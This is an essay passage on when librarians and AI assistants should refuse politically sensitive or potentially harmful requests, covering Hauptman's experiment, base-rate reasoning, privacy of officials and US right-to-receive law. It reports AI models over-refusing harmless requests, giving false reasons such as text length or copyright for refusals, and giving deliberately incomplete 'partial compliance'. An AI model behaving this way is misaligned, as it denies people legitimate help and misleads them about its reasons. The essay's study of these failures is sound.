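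They also involved deceiving librarians at work. Crowe and Anthes call it ethically unacceptable that Hauptman's subjects didn't know they were in an experiment, and *Alternatives to Deception*, a post on a Princeton University library blog, objects to using false patrons at all. Whitlatch argues in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* that test questions should represent every type of query. Requests like Hauptman's are far from typical even of ethical problems. In Luo's survey, the two most common kinds of ethical problem concerned copyright and privacy.

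Surveys let researchers study how librarians judge a request without deceiving anyone. In 2003, Ball and Oppenheim questioned 100 British librarians and 114 library students. They described a violent-looking person who asks for a book of fighting techniques and hints at using it on somebody. Of the librarians, 76% disagreed that withholding the book was permissible, and 12% favoured withholding it. The students were a little more cautious, with 20% in favour.

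People can claim to be more principled in a questionnaire than they are at work, and Ball and Oppenheim suspected that this had affected some of their other results. Only 6% of the librarians approved of giving some patrons special treatment, but one respondent was convinced that all librarians speed up requests from friends. The survey's results on dangerous-looking askers, however, match what the testers found at real desks.

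### Hauptman's argument for refusing

Much of the writing on librarians' ethics since Hauptman's experiment responds to him. He wrote in 1991 that there had been "virtually nothing available in the literature" on the subject before the experiment, though that overlooks the ALA's Code. His argument for refusing has four premises, and his critics have replied to most of them.

**Librarians have the same duty as everyone else not to help people injure others.** Hauptman's argument requires only this duty, and few of his critics deny it. Crowe and Anthes go further and say that every member of society must also prevent crime. That much larger duty could justify a good deal of snooping.

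**The duty still applies at the reference desk.** Hauptman believed the librarians had mistaken their professional role, providing information, for their whole responsibility. Crowe and Anthes compare them to doctors, who normally keep patients' secrets but must by law report gunshot wounds, child abuse and certain contagious diseases. The comparison shows that a professional duty can have exceptions. But the law specifies what doctors must report, and a doctor can see a gunshot wound, whereas a librarian would be guessing about something that hasn't happened.

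Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, accepts that there are exceptions but thinks Hauptman was wrong to describe the conflict as one between professional and personal ethics. If personal ethics could override professional duty, a librarian with a religious objection to birth control could refuse to help someone research it. Bunge instead sees a conflict between special obligations to the client and general obligations to other people, and a librarian's religion has no bearing on either.

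One of the British librarians in the survey by Ball and Oppenheim was unwilling to provide abortion information personally and would ask a colleague to take over. The asker still gets an answer if a colleague is on duty. Hauptman's views were closer to Bunge's than their quarrel suggests. In a list of rules that Luo reproduces, Hauptman later told librarians not to let personal commitments intrude, but also not to "sacrifice everything for the sake of information provision".

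The weakest premise is that **the librarians had good reason to think the visitor was dangerous**. John Swan, who also defended a Holocaust denier's right to exhibit at a library conference, replied that "Reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". Hauptman could answer that he had asked about destroying a house, not just for something to read. That should worry a librarian more than a shabby coat would. But a novelist might well ask the same thing, and the librarian could have found out more by asking Hauptman what he was working on.

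Refusing to help does little to prevent an attack if the material is on the open shelves, because a determined person will find it without the librarian, perhaps half an hour later. Hauptman could fairly reply that people shouldn't take part in a crime even when it would happen without them. But that argument applies only if there is a crime, so a librarian who relies on it still has to judge correctly what the asker intends.

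Crowe and Anthes hope that a librarian in this situation would put society first. Yet they don't think the librarians who helped Hauptman were unethical, because they were following their usual practice and didn't recognise that they faced an ethical choice. This is a reasonable view of how much to blame them. Their failure to recognise the choice is also a reason for libraries to discuss such requests in advance, since few people can think through a request about a bomb well while someone waits for an answer.

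Holt sums up Hauptman's view as a demand that librarians "narc on" suspicious patrons. But reporting someone to the police is much more serious than refusing to help them, and it would also break the promise of confidentiality.

### Three models of the librarian and the client

Bunge borrows three models of professional relationships from Michael Bayles's 1981 book *Professional Ethics* to decide how much a librarian may judge about an asker. The models differ in who makes which decisions.

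In the **paternalist** model, the professional decides for the client's own good. A librarian who follows it can infer from someone's age, manner or wording what they intend and whether they can cope with the material, and withhold it on that basis. If a withdrawn teenager asked for the killer's manifesto, this librarian might decide that the teenager shouldn't read it.

Bunge rejects this model because clients know their own situation better than the librarian does and have the right to direct their own lives. A respondent to Ball and Oppenheim gives an example of how the model can go wrong. A manager "disciplined" the respondent for letting a woman with Down's syndrome borrow a book about the biology of skin, because he considered it inappropriate for her.

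Dorothy Broderick, whom Bunge quotes, puts paternalist librarians in the same category as censors. She is convinced that most people with access to all points of view will choose the one that does the least damage, and she worries "far more about decisions based on ignorance than those based on information". She may well be right about most people, but her argument doesn't cover the exceptions Hauptman was worried about.

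In the **contract** model, the librarian and the client are equals who agree on a job. The librarian would have no reason to infer anything beyond what the client says, and would decide only whether to take the job and on what terms. This works well for a criminologist who requests the manifesto by title, but less well for a teenager who has heard about it online and doesn't know that scholars have written about its false claims. Bunge objects that librarians and clients usually aren't equals, because the librarian knows much more about finding information and the client often has more at stake.

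Bunge prefers the **fiduciary** model, in which both parties make judgements but the stronger one has special obligations to the weaker. Librarians judge which sources are good and how to search, while clients judge what they value, what they want to achieve and how to use the information. The librarian may infer how much help someone needs and should be open about the options. A librarian who secretly leaves something out for the client's own good is being paternalistic.

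Under this model, a librarian may ethically refuse a request only with "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the client means to do something illegal or injurious. A "vague suspicion" or the possibility of misuse isn't enough. Bunge adds that the librarian should consider how serious the harm would be, and should stay honest and courteous even when refusing.

He also uses a test from Bayles, in which the librarian asks what kind of society a reasonable person with liberal values would rather live in. Bunge thinks such a person wouldn't want libraries to restrict information because somebody might misuse it, but also wouldn't want librarians to knowingly assist in violence. The test gives clear answers at both extremes but is less helpful when the librarian is 10% sure that the person plans violence.

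The model has two other weaknesses. Bunge treats illegality as a reason to refuse, which is sensible in the democracy he has in mind but would do serious harm in a country where it is illegal to read about the opposition. And people who plan attacks rarely tell a librarian, so a rule that requires near certainty will almost never lead to a refusal. He says that both certainty and seriousness matter but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, which some arithmetic can help with.

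### A million requests for a manifesto

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 1,000,000 people ask for an extremist manifesto, and 10 of them mean to harm somebody. A librarian or an assistant screens the requests using a checklist, software or trained instinct. The screening catches 9 of the 10 dangerous people and wrongly flags only 2% of everybody else.

The test would wrongly flag about 20,000 people, 2% of the 999,990 who are innocent. That is roughly 2,200 innocent people for each dangerous one it flags. A flagged person has about a 0.045% chance of being dangerous. This is 45 times the chance for an average asker, so the test does provide information, but it falls far short of Bunge's "reasonably clear and certain knowledge".

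The number is low because the base rate, the share of dangerous people among everyone who asks, is low. For a flagged person to be more likely dangerous than innocent, the test would have to flag fewer than nine innocent people in the whole million, and no librarian's instinct is that accurate. In practice the true figure is probably below 2%, because someone planning an attack has good reason to seem ordinary, while a shy student asking for something embarrassing may look suspicious.

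Edili's *Ethical dilemmas for librarians and other information workers*, a German database of library ethics cases, contains a similar argument without the numbers. The head of a clinic asks a nearby library to remove books on suicide because they might tempt patients. In one suggested solution, the library refuses on the grounds that it would be irresponsible to deprive all its readers because of a few people. Edili also notes that vulnerable patients can then still get the books. Counting the innocent readers shows how many people a restriction would harm, but it doesn't remove the risk to the vulnerable ones.

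### When a small chance is enough

Refusal may be right even when innocent people greatly outnumber dangerous ones, depending on how much harm a dangerous person would do and how much of it a refusal would prevent.

Suppose that each of the ten dangerous people would kill 20 others, and that refusing them the manifesto would prevent only one attack in a thousand because it is easy to find elsewhere. Turning away everyone the test flags would then save 9 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.18 lives. At that rate, the library would have to refuse about 111,000 innocent people to save one life.

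Now suppose the request is for something hard to find that an attacker needs, so that refusing it prevents half the attacks. The test is just as inaccurate as before, but the same refusals save 9 × 20 × 0.5 = 90 lives. That is one life for every 220 or so innocent people refused, and most of those people would probably agree that the refusal was worth it.

The general rule is to refuse when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the person means harm, *d* is the share of the harm that refusing prevents, *H* is the size of that harm, and *c* is the harm done by refusing an innocent person. Nobody knows these numbers exactly for a real request, but even a rough estimate of *d* can be enough to decide. A helper who considers only *p* will focus on how suspicious the person seems, which is often the least reliable part of the calculation.

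Innocent people lose more than access to the manifesto, so *c* is not close to zero even though they can also find it elsewhere. Somebody has treated them as a possible murderer, and they may not come back with their next question. Bunge gives a milder example from schools. If librarians reported students they suspected of plagiarism, other students would avoid the librarians and perhaps the library, which he thinks would do more damage than the plagiarism.

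If the potential harm is large enough, the helper should refuse everybody, including people with excellent reasons, instead of trying to judge motives. The suspicion test misses one dangerous person in ten, and missing even one is unacceptable when a weapon could kill many thousands of people. Political research seldom involves anything this dangerous. A manifesto, a party programme or a history of an armed group contains mostly ideas, which are hard to keep from a determined reader and which everybody else needs in order to understand the danger.

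### The Nottingham arrests

In May 2008, British police arrested two men at the University of Nottingham over a document known as the al-Qaeda training manual. Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student researching al-Qaeda, had downloaded it from a US government website and sent it to Hicham Yezza, a friend who worked at the university. After somebody noticed it on Yezza's computer, the university contacted the police, who held both men for six days under terrorism law. The police charged neither with a terrorism offence, and in 2011 they paid Sabir £20,000 to settle a legal claim.

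The suspicion had some basis. A member of al-Qaeda is far more likely than the average person to have an al-Qaeda manual. But having the manual doesn't make someone likely to be a member, because there are so few members and scholars, journalists and officials have copies too. At a university where people study terrorism, research is by far the most likely explanation.

The possible harm was serious, so the university couldn't simply ignore the document, but it had options other than calling the police. Sabir's supervisor could have explained why he needed it, and its source was a good clue, since governments don't usually publish documents they consider too dangerous to read. Quick, easy checks like these could have greatly reduced *p* before anyone spent six days in detention.

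Even a headline can lead to the same mistake. Holt describes how Amy Simpson used a shared computer at her apartment complex in Raleigh, North Carolina, to read "Bomb School", a local newspaper's investigation of demolitions training at a military base. Some days later the police came to see her, thinking she might be a bomber. Whoever had seen her reading seems to have reacted to the title rather than the article's subject.

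### How assistants judge intent

An assistant mostly has the words of the request to go on, sometimes with earlier messages, and can't see whether someone looks violent. The company may also have put a separate filter in front of it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) includes an example in which Microsoft's Azure filter blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before OpenAI's o4-mini could reply. The question is alarming, but a crime novelist could ask it in the same words. The filter blocked it without judging who was asking, much as the title "Bomb School" alone brought the police to Amy Simpson.

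The same audit asked models to state their own rules, including whether the framing of a request matters. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule for requests concerning sexual violence was to refuse them however they were framed. This rule avoids misjudging anyone's motives, and nobody can get around it with a false story. But taken literally, it would also mean refusing a historian of wartime rape or a lawyer preparing a case. A model's stated rule is weak evidence of what it does, so the audit compares the two.

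A stated purpose is useful for choosing the right sources, but on its own it is poor evidence of whether someone is dangerous, because anyone can type "this is for my dissertation". An assistant that helps only people who give a good reason will teach dangerous people to give one and will refuse honest people who didn't think they had to explain themselves.

Companies can also infer intent from what they already know about a person. Van Otterlo contrasts the Slovenian librarians with Facebook's plan to predict suicides from users' posts, and imagines a message that puts a friend's chance of suicide at 0.63. Such a prediction might save the friend, but it could also be badly wrong, and giving it to two decimal places only makes it look more reliable than a librarian's hunch.

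### Over-refusal of political questions

Researchers call it over-refusal when an assistant refuses or evades a request that was legitimate and safe to answer. The people whose requests are refused or evaded correspond to the 20,000 innocent people. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found over-refusal on political topics even when nothing about the asker was suspicious.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly prompts models to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles about 421 social issues. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, which makes a refusal more likely to be about the subject than the wording. In September 2025, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

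These rates are low, but the task was about as harmless as any could be. They also don't measure political caution alone. In the first run, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. Dai and colleagues doubted this explanation because the models had repeated many longer texts, so they shortened the articles and ran the test again. The models also cited copyright in some refusals, though Wikipedia's licence permits copying. Someone who gets a false reason can't tell whether to shorten the request, rephrase it or go elsewhere.

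Some of the refusals were hard to predict. GPT-5 declined to repeat an article on the death penalty in Indonesia because of its graphic violence, but repeated the one on the death penalty in the United States. GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, without any announcement from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues suggest that the change may be related to the war in Gaza. Someone researching Israel could have been refused help in August with a request that the model had accepted in July.

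Companies can reduce over-refusal when they want to. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that its moderation policies would prioritise "intellectual freedom", a phrase familiar to librarians. GPT-5, released that August, refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Both models are now old, so their exact refusal rates matter less than the change between them.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on politically sensitive material, including content that governments had censored. Some models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American Llama 3.1, refused prompts with negligible malicious intent. The problem therefore isn't confined to models from countries with official censorship.

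Evidence is mixed on whether the country in a question affects refusals. That study found no effect. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests about the same political activity in different places, and found that Chinese-developed models' likelihood of refusing changed systematically when the request concerned China. An average over many countries could easily hide an effect specific to one, so the 2026 comparison is probably the better guide to questions about China. The 2026 paper found only limited support for the broader idea that Chinese models as a group refuse political requests in a distinctive pattern.

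*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on international conflicts with pairs of prompts that presented two versions of the same situation. The share of full refusals ranged from zero for Mistral-Small-3.2 to 22.2% for Qwen3.5-122B. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, refused 21.1% of the time, and its smaller one refused 0.7% of the time. If the conflicts made the questions too dangerous to answer, two models from the same company shouldn't differ by a factor of thirty.

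Qwen3.5-122B also fully refused one version and not the other in 18% of pairs. Someone who asked the refused version would have had no way of knowing that the other one worked. Suspicion of the asker can't explain the difference, because the researchers supplied both versions.

### How to refuse, and when to answer

Models also differ in how they refuse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright significantly more often than other models did, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to give at least some explanation. The sensitive subjects included politics, along with much more dangerous ones such as biological and chemical risks. When an assistant explains its refusal, the asker can correct a misunderstanding, such as a history question taken for a request to plan an attack. After a bare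 "I can't help with that", the asker doesn't know what to correct.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes several options between a bare refusal and a full answer. The assistant can explain why it declines, or decline and offer related information. It can also comply partially, which the study defines as giving a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. That last option is dishonest by Bunge's standard unless the assistant admits to leaving something out. An asker may mistake the partial answer for a complete one, which could be worse than a refusal for political research.

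If someone asks an assistant, "What did the gunman's manifesto say?" and gives no reason, the assistant should tell them. It can summarise the argument, attribute the claims to the gunman, point out which are false, and mention where he got his ideas. The answer would help a student, a worried parent or a journalist, but would give very little to a would-be attacker, who probably wants a cause and an audience more than a critical summary.

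If the person then writes, "He had a point about the politicians," the assistant has learned something about their opinions but very little about their intentions. Many people share a grievance with a killer but would never hurt anyone. The assistant should keep answering, and it can dispute the killer's reasoning with facts. Cutting the person off would leave the manifesto as their main source on the subject.

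If the person names a politician, says they want to finish what the gunman started, and asks where that politician will be on Friday, the assistant should refuse and say why. It no longer has to guess their intention from tone or reading habits, because they have stated it and asked for something that would help carry it out. The assistant should also refuse if they then claim to be writing a novel, since a real novelist could easily make up that detail.

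## Requests that could harm other people

An assistant that tells an angry person where a politician will be on Friday puts the politician at risk, and the politician isn't in the conversation to object. Third-party harm is harm that an answer may help the asker do to somebody else. Most political requests, including many that make a librarian uncomfortable, carry very little risk of it.

### What counts as third-party harm

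In a University of Malta master's thesis, *Controversial Materials in Academic Libraries*, Farrugia (2024) uses "controversial materials" to mean publications that people are likely to oppose because they consider them untruthful, objectionable, harmful or dangerous. This definition is good for predicting which books will attract complaints, but less useful for deciding how to answer a request, because a false book, an insulting book and a bomb manual need different treatment.

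Offence is different from harm to third parties. One of Luo's respondents wondered whether to include a picture of the Koran in a display of banned books, because placing it at the bottom of the poster might provoke somebody to violence. Any violence would come from the people who took offence, not from a reader the library had helped. The library may still want to move the picture, but if it treats offence as harm, whoever threatens the most will decide what it displays.

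Exposure to bad ideas is also different. Someone who reads a fascist's memoir may come to agree with it and eventually hurt somebody, but only after making many more decisions of their own. If that possibility were enough to make a book dangerous, almost any persuasive political book would count as dangerous.

The person asking may also be the one at risk. Another of Luo's respondents described a patron who injures herself and often asks for anatomy charts to avoid cutting into anything important. The librarian has a hard choice, since refusing might make the injuries worse. Objections to paternalism apply here because the patron has a say in what happens to her own body, but not when the danger is to somebody else who hasn't agreed to any risk.

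### When the motive matters

Political research can help someone find or harass a person, deceive voters, produce propaganda or recruit people for violence. Some requests are dangerous whoever makes them, while the risk of others depends on why the person is asking.

An address is as useful for vandalizing a house as for sending flowers, so the risk depends almost entirely on motive, which the helper usually can't see. The details of the request may still indicate the motive. People have many ordinary reasons to want someone's address, but very few to also want that person's car registration number and the time their children leave for school.

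Anyone might ask how past campaigns tricked people into missing an election, and election officials need to know. A request for a notice that gives the wrong polling date for a real town should be treated differently, because the notice's only use is to deceive the voters who receive it. Someone who trains poll workers can use a sample about an invented town instead.

Propaganda is harder to judge because honest campaigners also try to persuade people. An essay in favour of a war harms nobody just by being persuasive, but an author who posts it under forty invented names deceives readers about how many people agree. A helper who writes one essay can't know whether that will happen, but a request for forty versions in forty voices is a strong hint that it will.

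For requests about recruitment, the important distinction is usually between giving information and producing material a recruiter could use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives two examples about the armed group ISIS. The assistant should answer "Tell me about ISIS" with facts. It should refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join, but it can explain how such pamphlets work and how families can respond to them. Adding a disclaimer doesn't make the pamphlet acceptable, which is sensible because a recruiter would delete it.

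Librarians rarely have to decide whether to write a false notice or a pamphlet, because they usually find documents rather than write them. They have much more experience with requests for information about other people.

### Private information at the reference desk

Most of the privacy requests in Luo's survey were about library users. Parents asked about their children's accounts, people asked about their spouses', and faculty, students and staff regularly asked who had borrowed a particular book. One respondent described an FBI agent asking about a student the bureau was recruiting, but wasn't sure whether the agent had asked if the student owed money for overdue books or what the student had on loan.

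Luo was collecting examples of dilemmas, and the respondents often didn't say what they did. But one wrote that staff at their library always refuse to answer when police show them a photograph and ask if the person has been in the building. The respondent worried that these refusals had helped criminals and runaway children.

In all these cases the library would be disclosing something it knows only because somebody used the library. That isn't true of a senator's address in a published directory. Refusing to look the address up would protect the senator, but it would also withhold a published source from the person asking.

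Bunge reports that librarians don't think the harassment and loss of privacy that directories can cause are serious enough to justify restricting published information. He thinks they would decide differently if they knew the person asking planned violence. In his view, librarians have special duties to their clients because fulfilling those duties benefits a democratic society, so the duties can't require helping a client injure members of that society.

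Bunge also recommends a test derived from Kant, in which librarians ask whether they would do the same in a later, similar case. The test is particularly useful for requests about political figures, because a librarian who would look up the address of a senator they despise, but not of one they admire, isn't deciding based on risk.

The argument about directories is weaker now. A printed directory gives a name and address to someone who comes in and looks them up. An assistant that can search the web might add a photograph of the house, the senator's usual running route and the name of the children's school within a minute. Each fact may already be public, but having them together makes it much easier to find and follow someone.

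### Options between answering and refusing

The simplest option is to answer in full. The helper can also answer and add context, such as who made an accusation and whether a court has ruled on it. Context can protect somebody's reputation from a misleading answer, but it doesn't protect their physical safety, because someone who is given an address with a reminder to respect people's privacy can still go there.

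The helper can answer the general question and leave out any detail that identifies a target. If someone asks how extremists find officials' homes, the helper can describe property records and companies that sell personal data, and explain how officials get their information removed from some of these sources, without naming an official who is easy to find.

Another option is to **refer the asker to somebody else**, ideally someone who can check a fact or pass on a message. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes referral to improve accuracy. When Americans ask ChatGPT about voting, it shows information that a partner organisation compiles with election officials, and links to official sources. Referral reduces harm only if the other party adds some protection. For example, sending an angry person to a website that sells home addresses still helps them get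 the address.

Finally, the helper can **decline and say so**. The asker should know what the helper is withholding, and the helper shouldn't pretend it doesn't exist.

### Three requests about a senator

A helper who is asked how a senator has voted on military aid should answer in full, even if the asker is furious with the senator or writing an attack advertisement. The senator may lose an election because of the answer, but one of the main reasons to publish votes is to let voters judge politicians by them. Some context may help, because a senator can vote against a bill over a clause that has nothing to do with the aid.

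Someone may ask whether a senator took money from an arms company. People need this kind of information about those who govern them, but a careless answer could harm an innocent person. The helper should say who made the allegation, what evidence they gave, how the senator replied and what any court or ethics committee decided. A dropped prosecution doesn't prove the allegation false. If the only source is an anonymous post, the helper should say that no reliable source supports the claim.

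An assistant also has to make sure it has identified the right person. If it confuses the senator with a businessman of the same name, it can create an accusation that nobody has made, and a well-meaning user may repeat it.

If the asker then requests the senator's home address, the helper should openly decline and offer the office address instead. In a similar example from OpenAI's 2025 guidance, a user in Toronto can have the mayor's office phone number but not the mayor's personal number, and refusing to give out the office number counts as a mistake.

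Most people who want the senator's home address are harmless, and it may already be in a public record. The main reason to refuse anyway is that honest askers lose very little compared with the possible harm to the senator's family. Someone with a letter to deliver can send it to the office, and someone who wants to know whether the senator lives in the state can get an answer without the street name.

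A rule that protects the senator's family does make research harder for a few people. A reporter checking whether the senator wrongly claimed a tax break on a second home needs to know which house it is. The reporter can look it up in the property register, but that takes longer, and the rule also gives a dishonest senator a little protection.

Suppose someone asks about a private person, such as a woman filmed shouting at a protest. She has no legislative votes to look up, and how she votes in elections is secret. The helper can discuss what she did in the video, but an old, unrelated arrest is of little public interest. Her address is off limits, and her name usually is too if news reports haven't published it, because strangers could use the name to find everything else.

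Many people fall between the senator and the protester, so it makes more sense to ask whether the information concerns somebody's public role than to sort people into two groups. A village councillor is a public figure when the question is about planning decisions, but not when it is about the councillor's divorce. The senator's teenage daughter isn't a public figure.

### The British Library and the Taliban archive

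According to *The Taliban Sources Project* (Dunn, 2020), researchers based in southern Afghanistan built a private collection of Taliban documents between 2006 and 2011. The collection included poems, maps, memoirs, radio transcripts, ten volumes of laws and edicts, and full runs of dozens of official newspapers and magazines. The project's researchers digitised the material, an estimated two to three million words, and translated it into English. They hoped the British Library, some of whose staff had advised the project, would hold a master copy.

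In August 2015 the library declined. It recognised the archive's research value but believed the archive held "some material which could contravene the Terrorism Act". The library and similar institutions had jointly taken legal advice, which was not to make this type of material accessible. A consultancy representing the project said the library had reviewed only a catalogue of titles.

Shaheed Fatima explains the legal risk in Just Security, a web journal based at New York University's law school. A British law from 2000 makes it an offence to possess a record likely to be useful to somebody preparing an act of terrorism. Britain's highest court had narrowed this to records that give practical assistance. The law allows a "reasonable excuse", but the court had also held that a purpose other than terrorism doesn't automatically count as one. So the library couldn't be sure that research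 would be a defence.

An act of 2006 created two more offences. One is publishing statements that encourage terrorism, including some that glorify past attacks, and the other is providing a service that lets people read such material. A person can commit either offence recklessly, without intending to encourage anyone. A poem praising an ambush might therefore cause legal trouble even though it would teach nobody how to carry one out.

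The Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any prosecution, which should prevent absurd ones, but the library had no way to ask in advance. Checking millions of words would have been slow and expensive, and might still have missed something. Fatima concludes that the library's caution was predictable and that its critics should focus on the law.

Clive Walker disagrees with Fatima in Just Security's *A Short (Yet Still Forlorn) Reply in the Taliban Sources Project Debate*. The British government hadn't banned the Taliban as a terrorist organisation, so a further set of offences, which have no express academic defence, didn't apply. Walker thought that if the collectors had described the archive accurately, the remaining offences posed little threat and Fatima blamed the law too much. But he hadn't seen the documents, and Fatima is right that the remaining offences also apply to groups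 that aren't banned.

Other scholars were angrier. In *UK*, Price (2015) quotes James Fitzgerald, editor of the journal *Critical Studies on Terrorism*, who called the decision "completely, completely ridiculous" and said some lecturers no longer wanted to teach about terrorism because they might come under suspicion. One of the collectors, quoted in IOL's *British Library rejects Taliban trove*, said the archive contained no bomb recipes and that anyone who wants to understand a militant group has to read its documents.

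Strick van Linschoten, another of the project's founders, collects more of the reaction in *AFP covers the Taliban Sources Project* (2015). David Anderson, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, warned that police and cautious lawyers could read a broad law even more broadly than its text required. Rizwaan Sabir, whom police had arrested at Nottingham over the al-Qaeda manual, said self-censorship was inevitable under such laws.

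Nobody seemed to want responsibility for the decision. The library referred questions to the government, and the Home Office said it was a matter for the library.

CILIP holds that only the law should restrict access to lawful material, but no court had found any of the archive unlawful, and the library restricted access because the law *might* apply. Its incentives made this likely, since the police could prosecute it for accepting the archive but a disappointed historian could do very little about a refusal. The decision harmed researchers but brought the library only some bad publicity.

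The refusal probably didn't protect anyone either. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the University of Oslo put the archive online in 2020, and it is now free to use through the university's *Taliban Sources Repository*. Scholars waited five years for these documents, which became available only a year before the Taliban retook Kabul.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies have a similar incentive to be cautious, because one harmful answer can make the news while thousands of unnecessary refusals go unnoticed. But their published rules differ a good deal, especially on campaigning.

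OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* changed on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the assistant Grok.

| Company | Persuasion and elections | Extremist material | Personal information |
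|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No campaigning, lobbying, election interference or discouraging people from voting | No use for terrorism or hate-based violence | No profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation |
| Anthropic | No general ban on campaigning; no fake personas, hidden sponsors or false voting information | No inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism | No collecting private contact details without permission; no dossiers for harassment |
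| Google | No deceptive claims about democratic processes | No facilitating violent extremism | No tracking people without consent |
| SpaceXSI | No specific rule; general bans on impersonation and forged endorsements | No "pro-terrorist activities" | No stalking or doxing (publishing private details about someone) |

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaigning, which it defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to summarise public records or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce separate messages for different groups of voters, even if somebody checks each one before sending it. The rule applies to everyone, including a volunteer who wants one email for parents and another for pensioners.

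This rule is stricter than a library's would be. A librarian would help the volunteer find statistics on both groups and wouldn't ask how many emails they planned to send. OpenAI says it wants to give the public more time to adapt to AI, which is reasonable if assistants are unusually persuasive. But the rule is harder on a volunteer working alone than on a party with a communications office.

Anthropic also banned campaigning and lobbying as recently as October 2024 (*U.S. elections readiness*, 2024). Its rules now target deception instead, which is closer to library practice because an honest campaigner can get help whatever their cause. The current rules may be harder to enforce, since a company can count messages more easily than it can find out who is behind them.

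OpenAI's 2025 guidance for its models also restricts persuasion aimed at a particular person. In one example, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but it shouldn't tailor the persuasion to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A librarian would choose sources to suit the father's concerns. The guidance prevents some manipulation, but the father gets a less useful answer.

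In another way, the guidance is looser than library practice. It lets the assistant write a persuasive speech for a candidate, as long as the speech is for a general audience. A reference librarian would find examples of good speeches and leave the writing to the campaign.

Libraries are generally more permissive about extremist material than the 2025 guidance is, because they'll lend someone the original. Under the guidance, an assistant can translate or summarise forbidden material that the user has pasted in, but can't use a title or link to fetch it. A historian who already has an ISIS recruiting pamphlet can get help reading it, while one who has only the title may have to go to a library. The assistant can quote extremist propaganda to explain why it is harmful, but it has to label and criticise the quotation, whereas libraries don't attach a rebuttal to every book they lend.

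OpenAI replaced that guidance on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar" overall, though individual examples may have changed.

The companies are mostly stricter than libraries about personal information, but they differ on exceptions. A librarian would probably show the reporter investigating the senator's second home how to use the property register. The reporter might also get help under Anthropic's rules, which don't prohibit journalism unless it serves a forbidden purpose such as harassment. Google may make exceptions for educational or documentary work, or where the public benefit is large enough. OpenAI's 2025 guidance required the assistant to withhold private information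 even if it was already online, with no exception for informational or historical purposes.

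## The legal right to receive information

If an AI assistant refuses to answer a question, the user can try another assistant but probably can't sue. Americans have sued over books missing from public libraries, and for decades they had some reason to think a court would side with them. They relied on the First Amendment, which bars governments from abridging the freedom of speech and which the Supreme Court has long read as protecting readers and listeners as well as speakers. Since 2025, though, federal appeals courts have decided that it protects library users much less than librarians had hoped.

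### How a right to speak became a right to receive

The First Amendment doesn't mention reading or listening. In the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan traces the right to receive information to a 1943 Supreme Court case about Jehovah's Witnesses and a city's ban on door-to-door leafleting. The Court reasoned that the right to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it". A ban on listening restricts speech too, because speaking is of little use if the government can stop everyone from listening.

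The plaintiff in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) was a reader. A 1962 law told the Post Office to hold mail from abroad that it classed as communist political propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphleteer, sued when the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. All eight justices who took part sided with Lamont, because people would hesitate to ask for communist propaganda in writing, especially if they had a government job to lose. Justice William Brennan added that a marketplace of ideas would be barren if it had "only sellers and no buyers".

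*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) applied the right to obscene films. Police found the films while searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Six justices relied on his right to receive information and ideas "regardless of their social worth" and on the privacy of his home. Two years later, the Court allowed the government to prosecute people for mailing obscene material even to willing adults, which shows how much the Stanley ruling depended on the home.

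A government power can also override this right. In a 1972 case, American scholars wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government wouldn't let into the country. The Court accepted that the scholars had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but ruled against them because the government has the power to exclude foreigners.

In each of these cases, someone was willing to supply the material and the government interfered. A public library is part of the government, so a reader who objects to its choice of books wants the government itself to supply the material. Most of the later disagreement is about whether the right to receive information includes a right to have the government provide it.

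### Pico and the school board's nine books

In 1976, a school board in Island Trees, New York, removed nine books from its school libraries, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. The board called them anti-American, anti-Christian, antisemitic and "just plain filthy". Steven Pico and four other students sued. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the case should go to trial, but the five justices in the majority didn't agree on the reason.

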